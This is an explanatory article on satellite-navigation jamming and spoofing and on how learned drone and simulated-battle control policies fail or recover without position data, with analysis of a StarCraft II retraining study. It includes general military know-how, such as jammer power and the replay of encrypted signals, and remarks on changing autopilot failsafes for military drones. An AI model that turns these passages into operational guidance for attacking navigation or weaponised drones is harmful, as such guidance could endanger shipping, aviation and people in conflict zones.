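# How learned military control policies behave when satellite navigation is jammed

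## Satellite navigation, jamming and learned policies

Satellite navigation uses radio signals from satellites to determine a vehicle's position. Drones, guided weapons, ships and aircraft use it, and armies at war routinely jam or falsify the signals. A learned policy is a neural network that takes a list of numbers as input, often including the satellite position, and chooses the vehicle's actions. Researchers usually train such policies in simulators, where an exact position is always available. Jamming removes or corrupts the satellite position, so the policy has to act on inputs that may be very different from its training data.

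These systems are called global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). The United States runs GPS, Europe runs Galileo, Russia runs GLONASS and China runs BeiDou. All four work in much the same way.

### How a receiver gets a position

Each satellite broadcasts the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. According to the trade magazine ITS International, the receiver does this for four satellites and computes its three-dimensional location from the four distances.

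Three distances would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and a clock error of one microsecond shifts every distance by 300 metres. So the receiver treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown. For each satellite *i* it has one equation:

*dᵢ* = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *c·b*

Here *dᵢ* is the measured distance, *x* the receiver's position, *sᵢ* the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. The receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for all four unknowns, which are *b* and the three coordinates of *x*. If it has more than four, it can check the measurements against each other and discard one that does not fit.

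Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they arrive, after travelling more than 20,000 km. *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a slide deck from the United Nations' space office (UNOOSA), calculates that a 50-watt satellite transmitter covering 38% of the Earth's surface delivers about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ watts per square metre. A small antenna collects perhaps 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, and the minimum that GPS specifies for the civilian signal under open sky is about one-eleventh of that.

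That is less than the noise inside the receiver. The deck's figure for receiver noise, applied to a civilian signal about 2 MHz wide, puts the noise at roughly a hundred times the minimum signal. The receiver can still find the signal because it holds a copy of the code that each satellite transmits. It slides the copy along the incoming signal until it lines up with the satellite's code, and over many repetitions the code adds up while the noise averages out. A jammer tries to add so much noise that this method fails.

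A jammer needs little power because it is much closer to the receiver than the satellite is. One watt, radiated evenly in all directions, delivers about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per square metre at a distance of ten kilometres, some 3,000 times what the satellite delivers. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference* (2022), a notice from the US infrastructure security agency CISA, describes a single transmitter near Denver that broadcast on a GPS frequency by mistake in January 2022 and disrupted reception for 33 hours. The disruption reached about 50 nautical miles (93 km) on the ground and about 230 nautical miles (426 km) for aircraft at up to 36,000 feet. It reached farther for aircraft because the interference travels in straight lines, and hills and the curve of the Earth block more of it near the ground.

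### Jamming, spoofing and ordinary degradation

For a policy that takes the position as an input, the cause of the trouble matters less than what the receiver puts out.

Jamming overwhelms the satellite signal with radio noise. The US Federal Aviation Administration's definition, reproduced in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), covers emissions that do not imitate satellite signals but stop a receiver from acquiring and tracking them. Weak jamming may make the receiver lose a few satellites and report a position that jumps about, while strong jamming stops it from reporting a position at all. Both usually produce some sign of trouble. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the trade body of air traffic control providers, notes that aircraft electronics generally detect jamming and often alert the crew.

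Spoofing means sending false satellite signals so that the receiver computes a wrong position and reports it as correct. CANSO warns that current aircraft systems do not detect spoofing automatically, and that its effects can set in late and outlast the attack. A false signal also needs far less power than noise does, because the receiver is built to pick out that kind of signal. Comparing satellites does little against a careful spoofer, because a full set of false signals can agree perfectly. Some spoofing is crude. Hunt's *GPS jamming is emerging as an increasingly prevalent — and troubling — weapon*, a CNN report from the first days of the Iran war in 2026, describes ships whose equipment placed them at airports and at a nuclear power plant. Software can reject a jump like that by comparing it with the ship's speed, but a false position that drifts away slowly is much harder to detect.

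Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which resist many forms of spoofing, as the magazine European Security & Defence explains. An attacker can still record the genuine signal and rebroadcast it after a delay without breaking the encryption. Encryption also does not prevent jamming by noise, which the newer military signal resists mainly through higher power and a wider frequency range.

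Satellite navigation also degrades without enemy interference. Buildings, trees and hillsides block satellites, and when fewer than four remain the receiver loses its position. Reflected signals cause a less obvious fault. A signal that bounces off a wall travels a longer path, so the receiver overestimates the distance to that satellite and the reported position shifts, typically by metres or tens of metres. These faults tend to pass when the vehicle reaches open ground, but jamming can last for hours, longer than many small drones can stay in the air. Hunt cites the shipping analysts at Lloyd's List Intelligence, who found that interference with ships in the Gulf typically lasted three to four hours at a time.

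Jamming may affect only some of the vehicles in a team. *Total denial* means that no vehicle has satellite navigation, and *partial denial* means that only some do. Partial denial can occur because terrain shields one vehicle but not its neighbour, or because their receivers use different signals. Many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, while a modern phone uses all four satellite systems, according to AFP's *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (2026).

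### How common jamming is

According to the same AFP report, from March 2026, about 1,000 ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, roughly half the vessels in the area, had lost their position briefly or continuously. In November, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day.

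Counts of GPS disruptions are lower further from the fighting, and they sometimes fall. Latvia's state air traffic company recorded 848 disruptions from January to October 2026, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to the LETA news agency report *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026). The company recorded 26 in all of 2022.

These counts all cover bystanders, so they show how far the interference spreads but reveal little about what a drone at the front encounters. *Navigating Without GPS*, a 2026 policy paper from the Belfer Center, states that Russian forces have jammed and spoofed GPS continuously across Ukraine since 2022. A military drone may well have to fly through its own side's interference too. AFP describes Gulf states directing jammers at their own shores to ward off Iran's satellite-guided drones, and accepting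 the disruption to their own traffic.

Jammers also target radio links. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes a race over the control links of small drones in Ukraine. In 2023 most links used two main frequency bands. By 2025 they had spread across about 300 to 1,200 MHz to avoid jamming, and both sides had begun to fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, calls the video link an acute vulnerability for both armies. Since satellite navigation is under attack in the same theatre, a drone there can easily lose both its position and its link on one flight. It then cannot use one of the obvious remedies, which is to get a position from its operator or a teammate.

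Loss of the link is also a reason to make more decisions on board. The Belfer Center paper argues that this makes knowing the vehicle's position more important, because a vehicle without a pilot has to navigate by itself, with more precision and more frequent updates. The paper advocates buying alternatives to GPS, and it supports this point with reasoning about design, not measurements. The argument seems right for a vehicle that must reach a set of coordinates, but it holds less well for one that steers by camera towards something already in view.

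### What a learned policy does

For example, a drone might have to cross a field with a few masts in it to reach a goal. Ten times a second, software passes the policy an *observation*: the drone's position from the satellite receiver, its speed, the position of the goal, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions. The policy returns an *action*, such as a heading and a speed. After each action, a simulator moves the drone and computes a *reward*, perhaps one point for every metre gained towards the goal and minus 100 for hitting a mast.

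*Reinforcement learning* adjusts the network's internal weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

*J* = E[ *r₀* + *γr₁* + *γ²r₂* + … ]

where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for a little less. *Imitation learning* does without the reward and trains the network to copy the recorded actions of a human pilot or another controller. Both need a great deal of practice, often millions of steps, and a simulator provides it cheaply and without broken drones.

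The simulator also provides the drone's position directly, since it is a variable in the program. The easiest way to earn reward in this example is to subtract the drone's position from the goal's position and fly in the resulting direction, detouring around masts. Training will tend to find that solution, and the network gets no reward for learning a second method that works without the position.

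### Why unfamiliar inputs cause failures

Training constrains a network's output only for inputs like those in the training data. Many networks are piecewise linear, and outside the range of that data they continue along the last linear piece, so an extreme input can produce an extreme action. When an observation is meaningless, the network still returns a heading and a speed, normally without an error message.

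An observation can be unfamiliar to a policy even when every value in it is normal. Suppose the receiver freezes and keeps repeating its last position while the drone flies on at ten metres per second. The position and speed are each normal, but in training a moving drone's position always changed. Mistakes also compound, because a bad action takes the drone somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, where the next observation may be even less familiar.

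### Acting without seeing the true state

Some of the difficulty would remain even for a policy trained without satellite navigation. The *state* is the complete situation, including the drone's position, its speed and the location of every mast. The *observation* is the information the policy receives. Engineers call the problem *partial observability* when the observation leaves out something that matters for the decision.

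A deployed drone with a good satellite position has most of the information it needs to choose an action. Without that position, different states can produce the same observation. For example, two drones, one 50 metres to the left of the goal and one 50 metres to the right, may have the same speed and the same distance to the nearest mast. The first should turn right and the second left, but a policy that acts only on the current observation must treat them alike, however well it has been trained.

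A policy that retains past observations can estimate its position during an outage by adding up its measured motion since the last good position, a method called *dead reckoning*. Small errors in measured speed and heading also add up, so the estimate gets worse the longer the outage lasts. The policy could correct the estimate when it flies past a recognisable landmark such as a mast, but not over an empty field.

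### Which systems depend on position

How much jamming degrades a policy depends on the policy's job. A *flight controller* keeps the vehicle stable and holds the speed or attitude it is given. It works mainly from gyroscopes and accelerometers, which jamming does not affect, so a learned flight controller may still work adequately unless it has to hold a fixed point. A *navigation policy*, like the one in the example, decides where to go, so position is central to it. A policy that *coordinates a team* also uses the positions of other vehicles, so one vehicle's error feeds into its neighbours' decisions. Partial denial creates a separate problem for such a policy, because some of those positions are accurate and others are not.

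How much position error is tolerable depends on the mission. In the Belfer Center paper's examples, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it) must be accurate to within a metre in its final dive. A long-range surveillance drone without an accurate position brings back pictures that nobody can locate precisely enough to use. A supply vehicle that loses its position in a city stops, which may count as a safe outcome in one test and a failed delivery in another.

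### The question of retraining

Does a policy trained with good positions still work without them, and if it does not, must it be retrained? Answering this takes three scores on the same task. *J*(full) is the score with good positions. *J*(unadapted) is the score of the same policy, with no further training, once the positions are gone. *J*(retrained) is the score of a policy of the same design that has trained without them. The total fall then splits in two:

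*J*(full) − *J*(unadapted) = [ *J*(retrained) − *J*(unadapted) ] + [ *J*(full) − *J*(retrained) ]

The part of the performance loss that retraining recovers, *J*(retrained) − *J*(unadapted), is the *unfamiliar-input loss*. The part that remains, *J*(full) − *J*(retrained), is the *information loss*. Suppose a drone reaches its goal on 95% of flights with satellite navigation, 50% without it, and 85% without it after retraining. Then unfamiliar inputs account for 35 of the 45 percentage points lost, and missing information accounts for the other 10.

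The remedy depends on why performance falls. If it falls mainly because the policy has lost position information, further training on the same sensors will not do much, and the vehicle needs another source of position. If it falls mainly because the inputs are unfamiliar, retraining should help. Engineers might also be able to leave the policy unchanged and feed it a substitute position, for instance from a camera, that is close enough to the position data it was trained on.

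The accuracy of the measured split depends on how well the policy was retrained. If the retrained policy had too little training, or no memory for dead reckoning, its low score makes the information loss look larger than it is. Most of the available scores also come from simulators, where the experimenter decides what the receiver reports after the signal is lost. That choice alone can change how badly the unadapted policy performs.

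## What a policy receives when the position signal is lost

A learned policy seldom reads the satellite receiver directly. On most vehicles, software called a *state estimator* combines the receiver's output with other sensor data and passes the policy one estimate of position, speed and attitude (tilt and heading). When the satellite signal disappears, the estimator usually keeps producing a position for a while. Depending on the estimator's design, the policy can then receive anything from a pair of zeros to a wrong position that looks normal.

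### From the receiver to the action

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has a typical arrangement. Its estimator is a Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction. It predicts the vehicle's motion from accelerometers and gyroscopes, which report at least 100 times a second. When a satellite position arrives, the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards it. In one dimension,

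*x*(new) = *x*(predicted) + *K* · [ *z* − *x*(predicted) ], with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *z* is the position from satellite navigation, *P* is the variance of the prediction error, and *R* is the variance of the error in *z*. When the signal is good, *P* stays small and each correction is slight.

Strong jamming cuts off *z*. Weak jamming may do the same, because the estimator screens the receiver's output. By default, PX4 uses the data only after the receiver has had at least six satellites and a reported horizontal error below three metres for ten seconds. The receiver needs only four satellites to calculate a position, so it may still report one that the estimator rejects.

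Once the signal is lost, the filter only predicts, which is dead reckoning, and its error covariance *P* grows with every step. If the signal comes back after a long outage, *P* is much larger than the measurement noise covariance *R*. The Kalman gain *K* is then close to one, and the estimate jumps almost all the way to the satellite-derived position.

The estimator outputs more than coordinates. PX4's *VehicleLocalPosition (UORB message)* lists a flag for whether the position is valid, an estimated error in metres, a flag for dead reckoning, and the size of the latest sudden correction. Separate code builds the policy's observation from this output. A designer who trained the policy on exact simulated positions may well copy only the two coordinates, so that the policy receives the same kind of input whether the error is one metre or five hundred.

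### Which inputs jamming affects

*Absolute coordinates* place the vehicle on a map, and jamming affects them directly. The software normally calculates the *offset to a goal*, such as "300 metres east and 400 metres north", by subtracting the vehicle's position from the goal's stored coordinates, so a 50-metre error in the position causes a 50-metre error in the offset. The exception is a goal that the vehicle can see and measure with a camera or radar.

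*Distances and bearings* to visible objects come from the vehicle's own sensors, so jamming does not affect them. A policy that uses only these, for instance to follow a truck or keep clear of trees, needs no satellite signal. However, the distance to an obstacle can also come from a stored map, and the distance to a teammate can come from positions the two vehicles report by radio. Both of these depend on the satellite signal. Jamming often affects speed estimates too, because the estimator uses the receiver's measurements of both speed and position.

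A simulator can compute all of these inputs from exact coordinates, so the difference between them disappears. An experimenter simulating jamming has to decide which inputs would fail on the real vehicle.

### What stands in for a missing position

A standard network has a fixed number of inputs, so the software must supply a value even when the position is missing. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), a study of models that read sensors in fusion experiments, compares filling gaps with zeros, the average from the training data, and the last valid reading. It records which zeros are artificial, because a real reading can be zero. A drone's software can also pass on the dead-reckoned estimate or add a flag that marks the position as invalid.

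Replacing a missing position with zeros is easy to program but can cause serious errors, because (0, 0) is also a valid position. PX4 measures position from the point where the estimator started, so (0, 0) is normally the launch point. In a simulator that scales its map from −1 to 1, (0, 0) is the centre of the map.

Suppose the goal is 300 metres east and 400 metres north of the launch point, and the drone is now 300 metres east and 200 metres north of it. The drone should fly due north for 200 metres. If the software sets the lost position to zero, it computes an offset to the goal of 300 metres east and 400 metres north, and the drone flies 37 degrees to the right of the correct course. The offset never shrinks, so the drone keeps going. If the software sets the offset to zero instead, the policy receives the input that meant "arrived" in training. The drone may then hover, or it may do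 something arbitrary if every training flight ended on arrival.

Zeros may also have other meanings. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of simulated battles in StarCraft II, zeroes a unit's coordinates under jamming, but also uses zeros for other units that are dead or out of sight. Substituting the average position from training has much the same fault as substituting zeros, since the average is also a fixed place on the map.

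The last good position is nearly right at first, but its error grows at the speed of the vehicle. At ten metres per second, the error reaches 100 metres after ten seconds and 600 metres after a minute. A policy that steers by the offset to its goal keeps roughly its last heading and flies past the goal.

A dead-reckoned value follows the vehicle's motion, so over short outages it is usually much closer to the true position. Its errors are also much harder to notice, because the coordinates change smoothly and agree with the reported speed, as they did in training. The policy steers to the wrong place, and on arrival it receives the same inputs as at the real goal. Because these inputs resemble those in training, the harm probably comes mostly from lost information, whereas zeros also cause harm by being unlike the training inputs.

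A validity flag helps only if the policy has learned to respond to it. If the flag read "valid" throughout training, the network never had to learn a response to "invalid", and switching the flag may change the action arbitrarily. Unlike a yes-or-no flag, an estimated position error in metres can show a gradual decline, but the policy can use it only if training included large errors.

### How fast dead reckoning drifts

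A stationary accelerometer should measure no horizontal acceleration. A real one has a small, nearly constant error called a *bias*, *b*. The estimator adds up acceleration to get speed and adds up speed to get position, so after time *t* the bias has produced

speed error = *b·t*

position error = ½ *b·t*²

A bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute and ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 metres after ten minutes.

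Attitude errors make this worse. An accelerometer also responds to gravity, and the estimator removes gravity by using its own estimate of which way is down. If that estimate is off by a small angle *θ*, a part of gravity equal to about *g·θ* remains and looks like horizontal acceleration. A tilt error of 0.06 degrees is enough to produce 0.01 m/s², as much as the accelerometer bias in the example. Gyroscopes have a bias too, *b*(gyro), which makes the tilt error grow steadily. The position error from this source grows with the cube of time:

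position error = ½ *b·t*² + ⅙ *g·b*(gyro)·*t*³

VectorNav, a maker of inertial sensors, derives a fuller formula that includes random noise and applies it to representative sensors:

| Sensor grade | Accelerometer bias | Gyroscope bias | Drift after 1 minute | Drift after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 0.1 m/s² | 100° per hour | 400 m | 200 km |
| Industrial | 0.01 m/s² | 10° per hour | 40 m | 20 km |
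| Tactical | 0.001 m/s² | 1° per hour | 5 m | 2 km |
| Navigation | 0.0001 m/s² | 0.01° per hour | 0.5 m | 100 m |

The industrial sensor has the same accelerometer bias as the worked example, which causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Its gyroscope bias adds about 17 metres after one minute and about 17 kilometres after ten. For a drone flying straight at ten metres per second, the dead-reckoned position after ten minutes is therefore worse than the last position received before the signal was lost, which would be six kilometres out.

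The US Navy laboratory report *Drift Improvement with Reinforcement Training* (Onners, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) lists industrial sensors as the grade for drones. It puts their *holdover time*, the time they remain usable without satellites, at under a minute.

VectorNav's figures assume a stationary sensor with well-calibrated biases, so a manoeuvring vehicle with the same sensor would drift faster. *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy course text, explains that gravity and the Earth's curvature make horizontal errors swing back and forth about every 84 minutes. This changes the formula's result by only about 5% at ten minutes, but makes it of little use for estimating drift over an hour.

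Many drones drift far less than the table suggests, because the estimator also uses an airspeed sensor or a downward-facing camera. A post on PX4's forum, *Neat experiements with fixed wing loss of GPS*, describes test flights in which the team switched off GPS on a fixed-wing aircraft. On one flight the aircraft circled steadily for more than six minutes before the autopilot declared its position lost. The team then turned GPS back on and used the jump in the estimated position to see how far it had drifted. After a few flights, it seemed to the poster that the estimator's error figure was too small. If that is common, a policy that relies on this figure would be warned too late.

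### Removing the input from a trained policy

In an early experiment, *Air Learning* (Krishnan, Boroujerdian and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone to a goal in an arena 50 metres square. The policy received a depth image (the distance to whatever each pixel shows), the drone's speed, and a "position" input consisting of the offset and distance to the goal. The researchers then removed one input at a time, including the entire position input, without retraining the policy.

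In an arena with no obstacles except the walls, the success rate fell from 91% to 42% without the position input. Krishnan and colleagues explain that the drone could still use the depth image to avoid obstacles but could no longer locate the goal. It wandered, and in 42 of 100 flights it happened to reach the goal before hitting a wall or running out of time. It would rarely find the goal this way in a field several kilometres wide.

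Removing the speed input cut success to 53%, and removing the depth image cut it to 7%. The speed result is surprising, because a drone that knows the offset to its goal and can see the walls should manage without a speed reading. It suggests that some of the damage came from unfamiliar inputs and not only from missing information. The experiment had no retrained policy for comparison, so it cannot show how much. The experiment was also harsher than an outage in which the estimator continues by dead reckoning, because the policy lost all information about the goal at once.

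### What the autopilot does in the meantime

A learned policy often runs on a separate computer and sends commands to an autopilot, which has its own rules for when position is lost. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the autopilot accepts position commands only with a valid position estimate, and velocity commands only with a valid velocity estimate. It accepts attitude and rotation rate commands without either estimate. A policy that commands attitude can therefore stay in control during jamming, but it has to handle the missing position itself.

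When a flight mode needs a position and the estimate becomes invalid, the autopilot takes over. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a multicopter in automatic flight first tries to return to its launch point. If it has no valid global position, it lands where it is, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends.

Other multicopter autopilots behave similarly. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a default switch to landing, including in Guided mode, which accepts commands from an outside computer. INAV's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection* describes an emergency landing in automatic modes after two seconds of invalid position. DJI's drones switch to a mode that doesn't hold position, so they drift with the wind. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* reports that they switch after about 3 to 11 seconds, depending on the model, so two drones side by side can react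 to the same jamming at different times.

Fixed-wing aircraft are more likely to keep flying. The fixed-wing edition of ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* states that a bad estimate triggers no failsafe action in fixed-wing flight. PX4 treats a fixed-wing aircraft's position as valid as long as a working airspeed sensor limits the drift, although operators can set a separate limit on the estimated error. A policy on such an aircraft can receive a drifting position for many minutes while that position is still marked as valid.

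When the autopilot takes over, the policy may keep commanding forward flight while its observations show the drone descending, a combination that was probably not in its training data. If the policy stops sending commands because the position is invalid, PX4 treats the interruption as a failure of the external computer and starts a different emergency procedure. The policy may not regain control when the signal returns. According to ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, a copter that loses GPS flies on normally for 7 to 10 seconds, then heads home by dead reckoning and stays in that mode even if GPS recovers.

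The position estimate can also jump while the policy is still in control. ArduPilot rejects satellite positions that disagree strongly with its prediction, but after about seven seconds of disagreement it resets its estimate to the satellite position, even if that position is wrong. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* describes an experimental alternative for vehicles with other position or speed sensors. It avoids such resets and lets a mission continue through an outage, but the vehicle may move jerkily when the signal returns if the estimate has drifted.

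These rules limit how far some simulator results carry over to real vehicles. An experiment that only replaces the policy's position with zeros lets the policy keep flying for the rest of the mission, but many multicopters on default settings would start to land within seconds. Builders of military drones can change those settings and have good reason to, because a drone that lands in enemy territory is usually lost.

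## The StarCraft experiment on denied GPS and retraining

Unlike the *Air Learning* experiment, a 2024 study of simulated StarCraft II battles included retrained policies to compare with the originals. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and SRI International, an American research institute, ran the study, in which a jammed unit's coordinates become zeros.

In three battles, policies trained with GPS won 87% to 97% of games when they had it and 68% to 73% when no unit had it. In two of the battles, new policies trained without GPS won almost as often as the original policies did with it. In the third, they did no better than the original policies did without it. Poor training probably explains the third result more than the lack of position data does, because other policies have won nearly every game on the same map without receiving map coordinates.

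### The game and the policies

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned the commercial war game StarCraft II into a set of small battles for research. Each unit on one side acts only on what it observes within a circle around itself. The game's scripted AI commands the other side.

In this standard version, a unit observes the distance, relative coordinates, health and type of every other unit inside its circle, but not its own coordinates on the map. The SRI and Army researchers added those coordinates as a GPS input and set them to zero under jamming, but left the relative coordinates unchanged. A jammed unit can still detect that an enemy is four pixels to its left (the study measures distance in pixels), but it no longer has a direct reading of its own position on the map.

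The paper does not state the origin of the GPS coordinates. In the training data of the standard version, Samvelyan and colleagues measure positions from the centre of the map. If the GPS input follows the same convention, every jammed unit receives the coordinates of the map's centre.

The training method builds on QMIX, a widely used algorithm for teams. Each unit's network estimates a value *Qᵢ* for every action open to it, roughly the future reward the team can expect. During training, a second network combines the values of the chosen actions into one value for the whole team:

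*Q*(team) = *f*(*Q₁*, …, *Qₙ*; *s*), with ∂*Q*(team)/∂*Qᵢ* ≥ 0

Here *s* is the true state of the game. The condition on the right means that raising one unit's value never lowers the team's value. Each unit can therefore pick its own highest-value action, and together these choices give the highest team value. The second network is needed only during training.

Even the policies without GPS had help from exact positions during training, because the second network used the true state. A simulator provides that state automatically, but anyone retraining on real vehicles would need another way to measure the vehicles' positions.

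The units also exchange short learned messages, which each unit uses to build a picture of the whole battlefield. Their networks have memory, so a unit could in principle keep track of its own movements after losing GPS. Training ran for 20 million steps.

### The three battles

In *Air-Ground Recon*, the learning side has one aircraft and ten ground units against a single enemy. All ten ground units must attack the enemy to destroy it before time runs out. According to *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, the aircraft and the enemy start together in one of the map's four corners, while the ground units start at random places across the map. Most ground units therefore have to travel towards an enemy they cannot see. Under partial denial, only the aircraft kept GPS.

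*Withdrawing Attack* sets three units against five. The three are faster in retreat, but the enemy's type of unit is strong against theirs. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the three can win only by *kiting*, which means making the enemy chase them, staying far enough ahead to avoid damage, and killing their pursuers one at a time. Under partial denial, one randomly chosen unit kept GPS.

*TigerClaw* recreates a combat scenario that Army experts developed at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Moore, Georgia. An armoured force with helicopters and scouts faces an enemy battalion with artillery, in terrain where a dry riverbed has only four usable crossings. The learning side wins by killing 80% of the enemy's units. Under partial denial, the helicopter and scout platoons kept GPS.

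The researchers report these average win rates, over 5,000 games each:

| Battle | GPS for all | Partial denial | Total denial | Retrained without GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-Ground Recon | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Withdrawing Attack | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TigerClaw | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The first three columns of numbers are for policies trained with GPS for every unit and given no further training. The last column is for policies trained without GPS from the start that fought under total denial.

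In Air-Ground Recon, the policy still won 68% of its games, but its share of losses rose from 3% to 32%, more than tenfold. The share of losses roughly quadrupled in Withdrawing Attack and doubled in TigerClaw.

### How much retraining recovered

The fall in win rate can be divided into unfamiliar-input loss and information loss by subtraction, although the researchers do not do this themselves. In Air-Ground Recon, the total fall is 0.97 − 0.68 = 0.29. Retraining recovers 0.94 − 0.68 = 0.26, which is the unfamiliar-input loss, and the remaining 0.03 is the information loss.

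| Battle | Total fall | Unfamiliar-input loss | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-Ground Recon | 0.29 ± 0.014 | 0.26 ± 0.015 | 0.03 ± 0.008 |
| Withdrawing Attack | 0.23 ± 0.015 | 0.00 ± 0.018 | 0.23 ± 0.015 |
| TigerClaw | 0.14 ± 0.015 | 0.15 ± 0.015 | −0.01 ± 0.013 |

The margins are 95% sampling errors, also calculated from the published win rates. A win rate *p* measured over *n* independent games has a standard error of

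√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a win rate of *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 5,000, the standard error is 0.0065, so the 95% margin is about ±0.013. The margin for a difference between two win rates is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Rounding the win rates to two decimals can shift each difference by up to another 0.01.

The negative information loss in TigerClaw is within its margin of error, so it is not evidence that policies fight better without GPS. The large falls are far outside their margins, so luck in the test games does not explain them.

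These margins leave out variation between training runs, which is probably a larger source of error. The 5,000 games measure how well one particular policy plays. Training starts from random weights and tries random actions, so a second run with the same settings can produce a better or worse policy. The researchers give one win rate for each condition but do not say how many training runs it covers or how much the runs differed.

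Samvelyan and colleagues recommend several independent runs for their set of battles and used five. Their set includes the map used for Withdrawing Attack but not the other two maps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares algorithms over six runs each. The standard deviation between runs was 2.4 percentage points for QMIX on the Withdrawing Attack map and 34 points for another algorithm on one of the harder maps.

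The 2024 study contains a hint of such variation. In its other tests, the same method wins practically every game of Withdrawing Attack under normal conditions, compared with 0.93 in the GPS test. Part of the gap may come from the number of message rounds per step, since a version with one round won 0.98 of its games and a version with three won 0.93. Even so, a change unrelated to jamming moved the result by several percentage points. The 0.26 recovered in Air-Ground Recon is probably large enough to appear again if the experiment were repeated, but the remaining 0.03 could easily vanish or double.

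### Why the battles may differ

The researchers do not explain why retraining helped in two battles and not in the third, but another of their tests may help explain it. They shortened the distance at which units could see, again without retraining. Cutting it from nine pixels to three lowered the win rate from 1.0 to zero in Withdrawing Attack, but only from 0.99 to 0.92 in Air-Ground Recon. So what a unit can see around it matters far more in Withdrawing Attack than in Air-Ground Recon.

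That fits the tasks, because a ground unit in Air-Ground Recon must head for an enemy far outside its view. The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract the unit's own map position from the enemy's, and a policy trained with GPS probably learned something like this. With zeros in place of its own position, the unit would compute a wrong direction, just as a drone does when it subtracts (0, 0) from its goal.

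This would also explain why partial denial was as bad as total denial in that battle. The aircraft starts next to the enemy, so its GPS position is a good guide to the enemy's position. But a ground unit that does not know its own position cannot work out the direction to the enemy, because that requires subtracting its own position from the enemy's.

The retrained policies won 94% of games with no GPS on any unit, but how they did so is less obvious. They may have counted their own moves. A unit in this game moves a fixed number of pixels north, south, east or west, so a network with a memory could track its position by dead reckoning with almost no drift if it knew where it started. The researchers built an optional input for the starting positions of all units, but do not say whether the GPS test used it. In this battle, knowing the starting positions raised the win rate of plain QMIX,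 which has no messages, from 47% to 99%.

If that explanation is right, the small information loss in Air-Ground Recon would not carry over to a real drone. A game unit moves in error-free steps, but an industrial-grade inertial sensor without other aids can drift by tens of metres in the first minute, and retraining cannot remove that drift.

TigerClaw seems to lie between the other two. Its units see 30 pixels in normal conditions, and the riverbed limits their routes, so a unit with a wrong position has fewer ways to get lost. This may be why the drop was smallest there. The retrained policies did as well as those with GPS, so they could learn to get whatever the coordinates contributed from another source.

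The Withdrawing Attack result is puzzling. Kiting depends on the distance and direction to the nearest enemies, which jamming doesn't affect. Map coordinates might help a unit avoid backing into a corner, but it is hard to see why losing them should lower performance by 23 percentage points. It is even harder to see why a policy trained without them does no better.

### Is 0.70 the best a policy can do without GPS?

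Other results on the same map suggest that policies can learn to win without GPS. The standard version of the battle gives each unit only relative coordinates, so every policy in it fights without GPS. In the original tests by Samvelyan and colleagues, QMIX won 87% of games and a simpler algorithm won 91%. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, QMIX won 98.4%, and two other algorithms acting on local observations won 99% to 100%.

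A 2023 paper by Yu and colleagues, from the same group, describes no GPS input, but its method did receive the starting positions of all units. The method won 99.7% of games on this map. Plain QMIX, which received neither starting positions nor messages, won 99.8%.

The 2024 policies that won nearly every game in other tests may not have had GPS either. The researchers mention training with GPS specifically in connection with the denial test, which suggests that the other tests went without it, although they never say so directly.

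Other algorithms do much worse on this map with the same kind of information. In tests by Samvelyan and colleagues, one won 45% of games and another won none. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* lists a 78.9% win rate for a third. A low score on this map can therefore result from how a policy was trained, even without jamming.

None of these is a controlled comparison with the 2024 study, because the networks, the length of training and the test procedures all differ, but together they make it very unlikely that missing coordinates limit a policy to 0.70 in this battle. The 2024 researchers also noticed that when they trained without GPS in this battle, the units' picture of the battlefield became less accurate as training went on, while in the other two battles it steadily improved. They suggest that training traded some of the picture's accuracy for a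 better policy.

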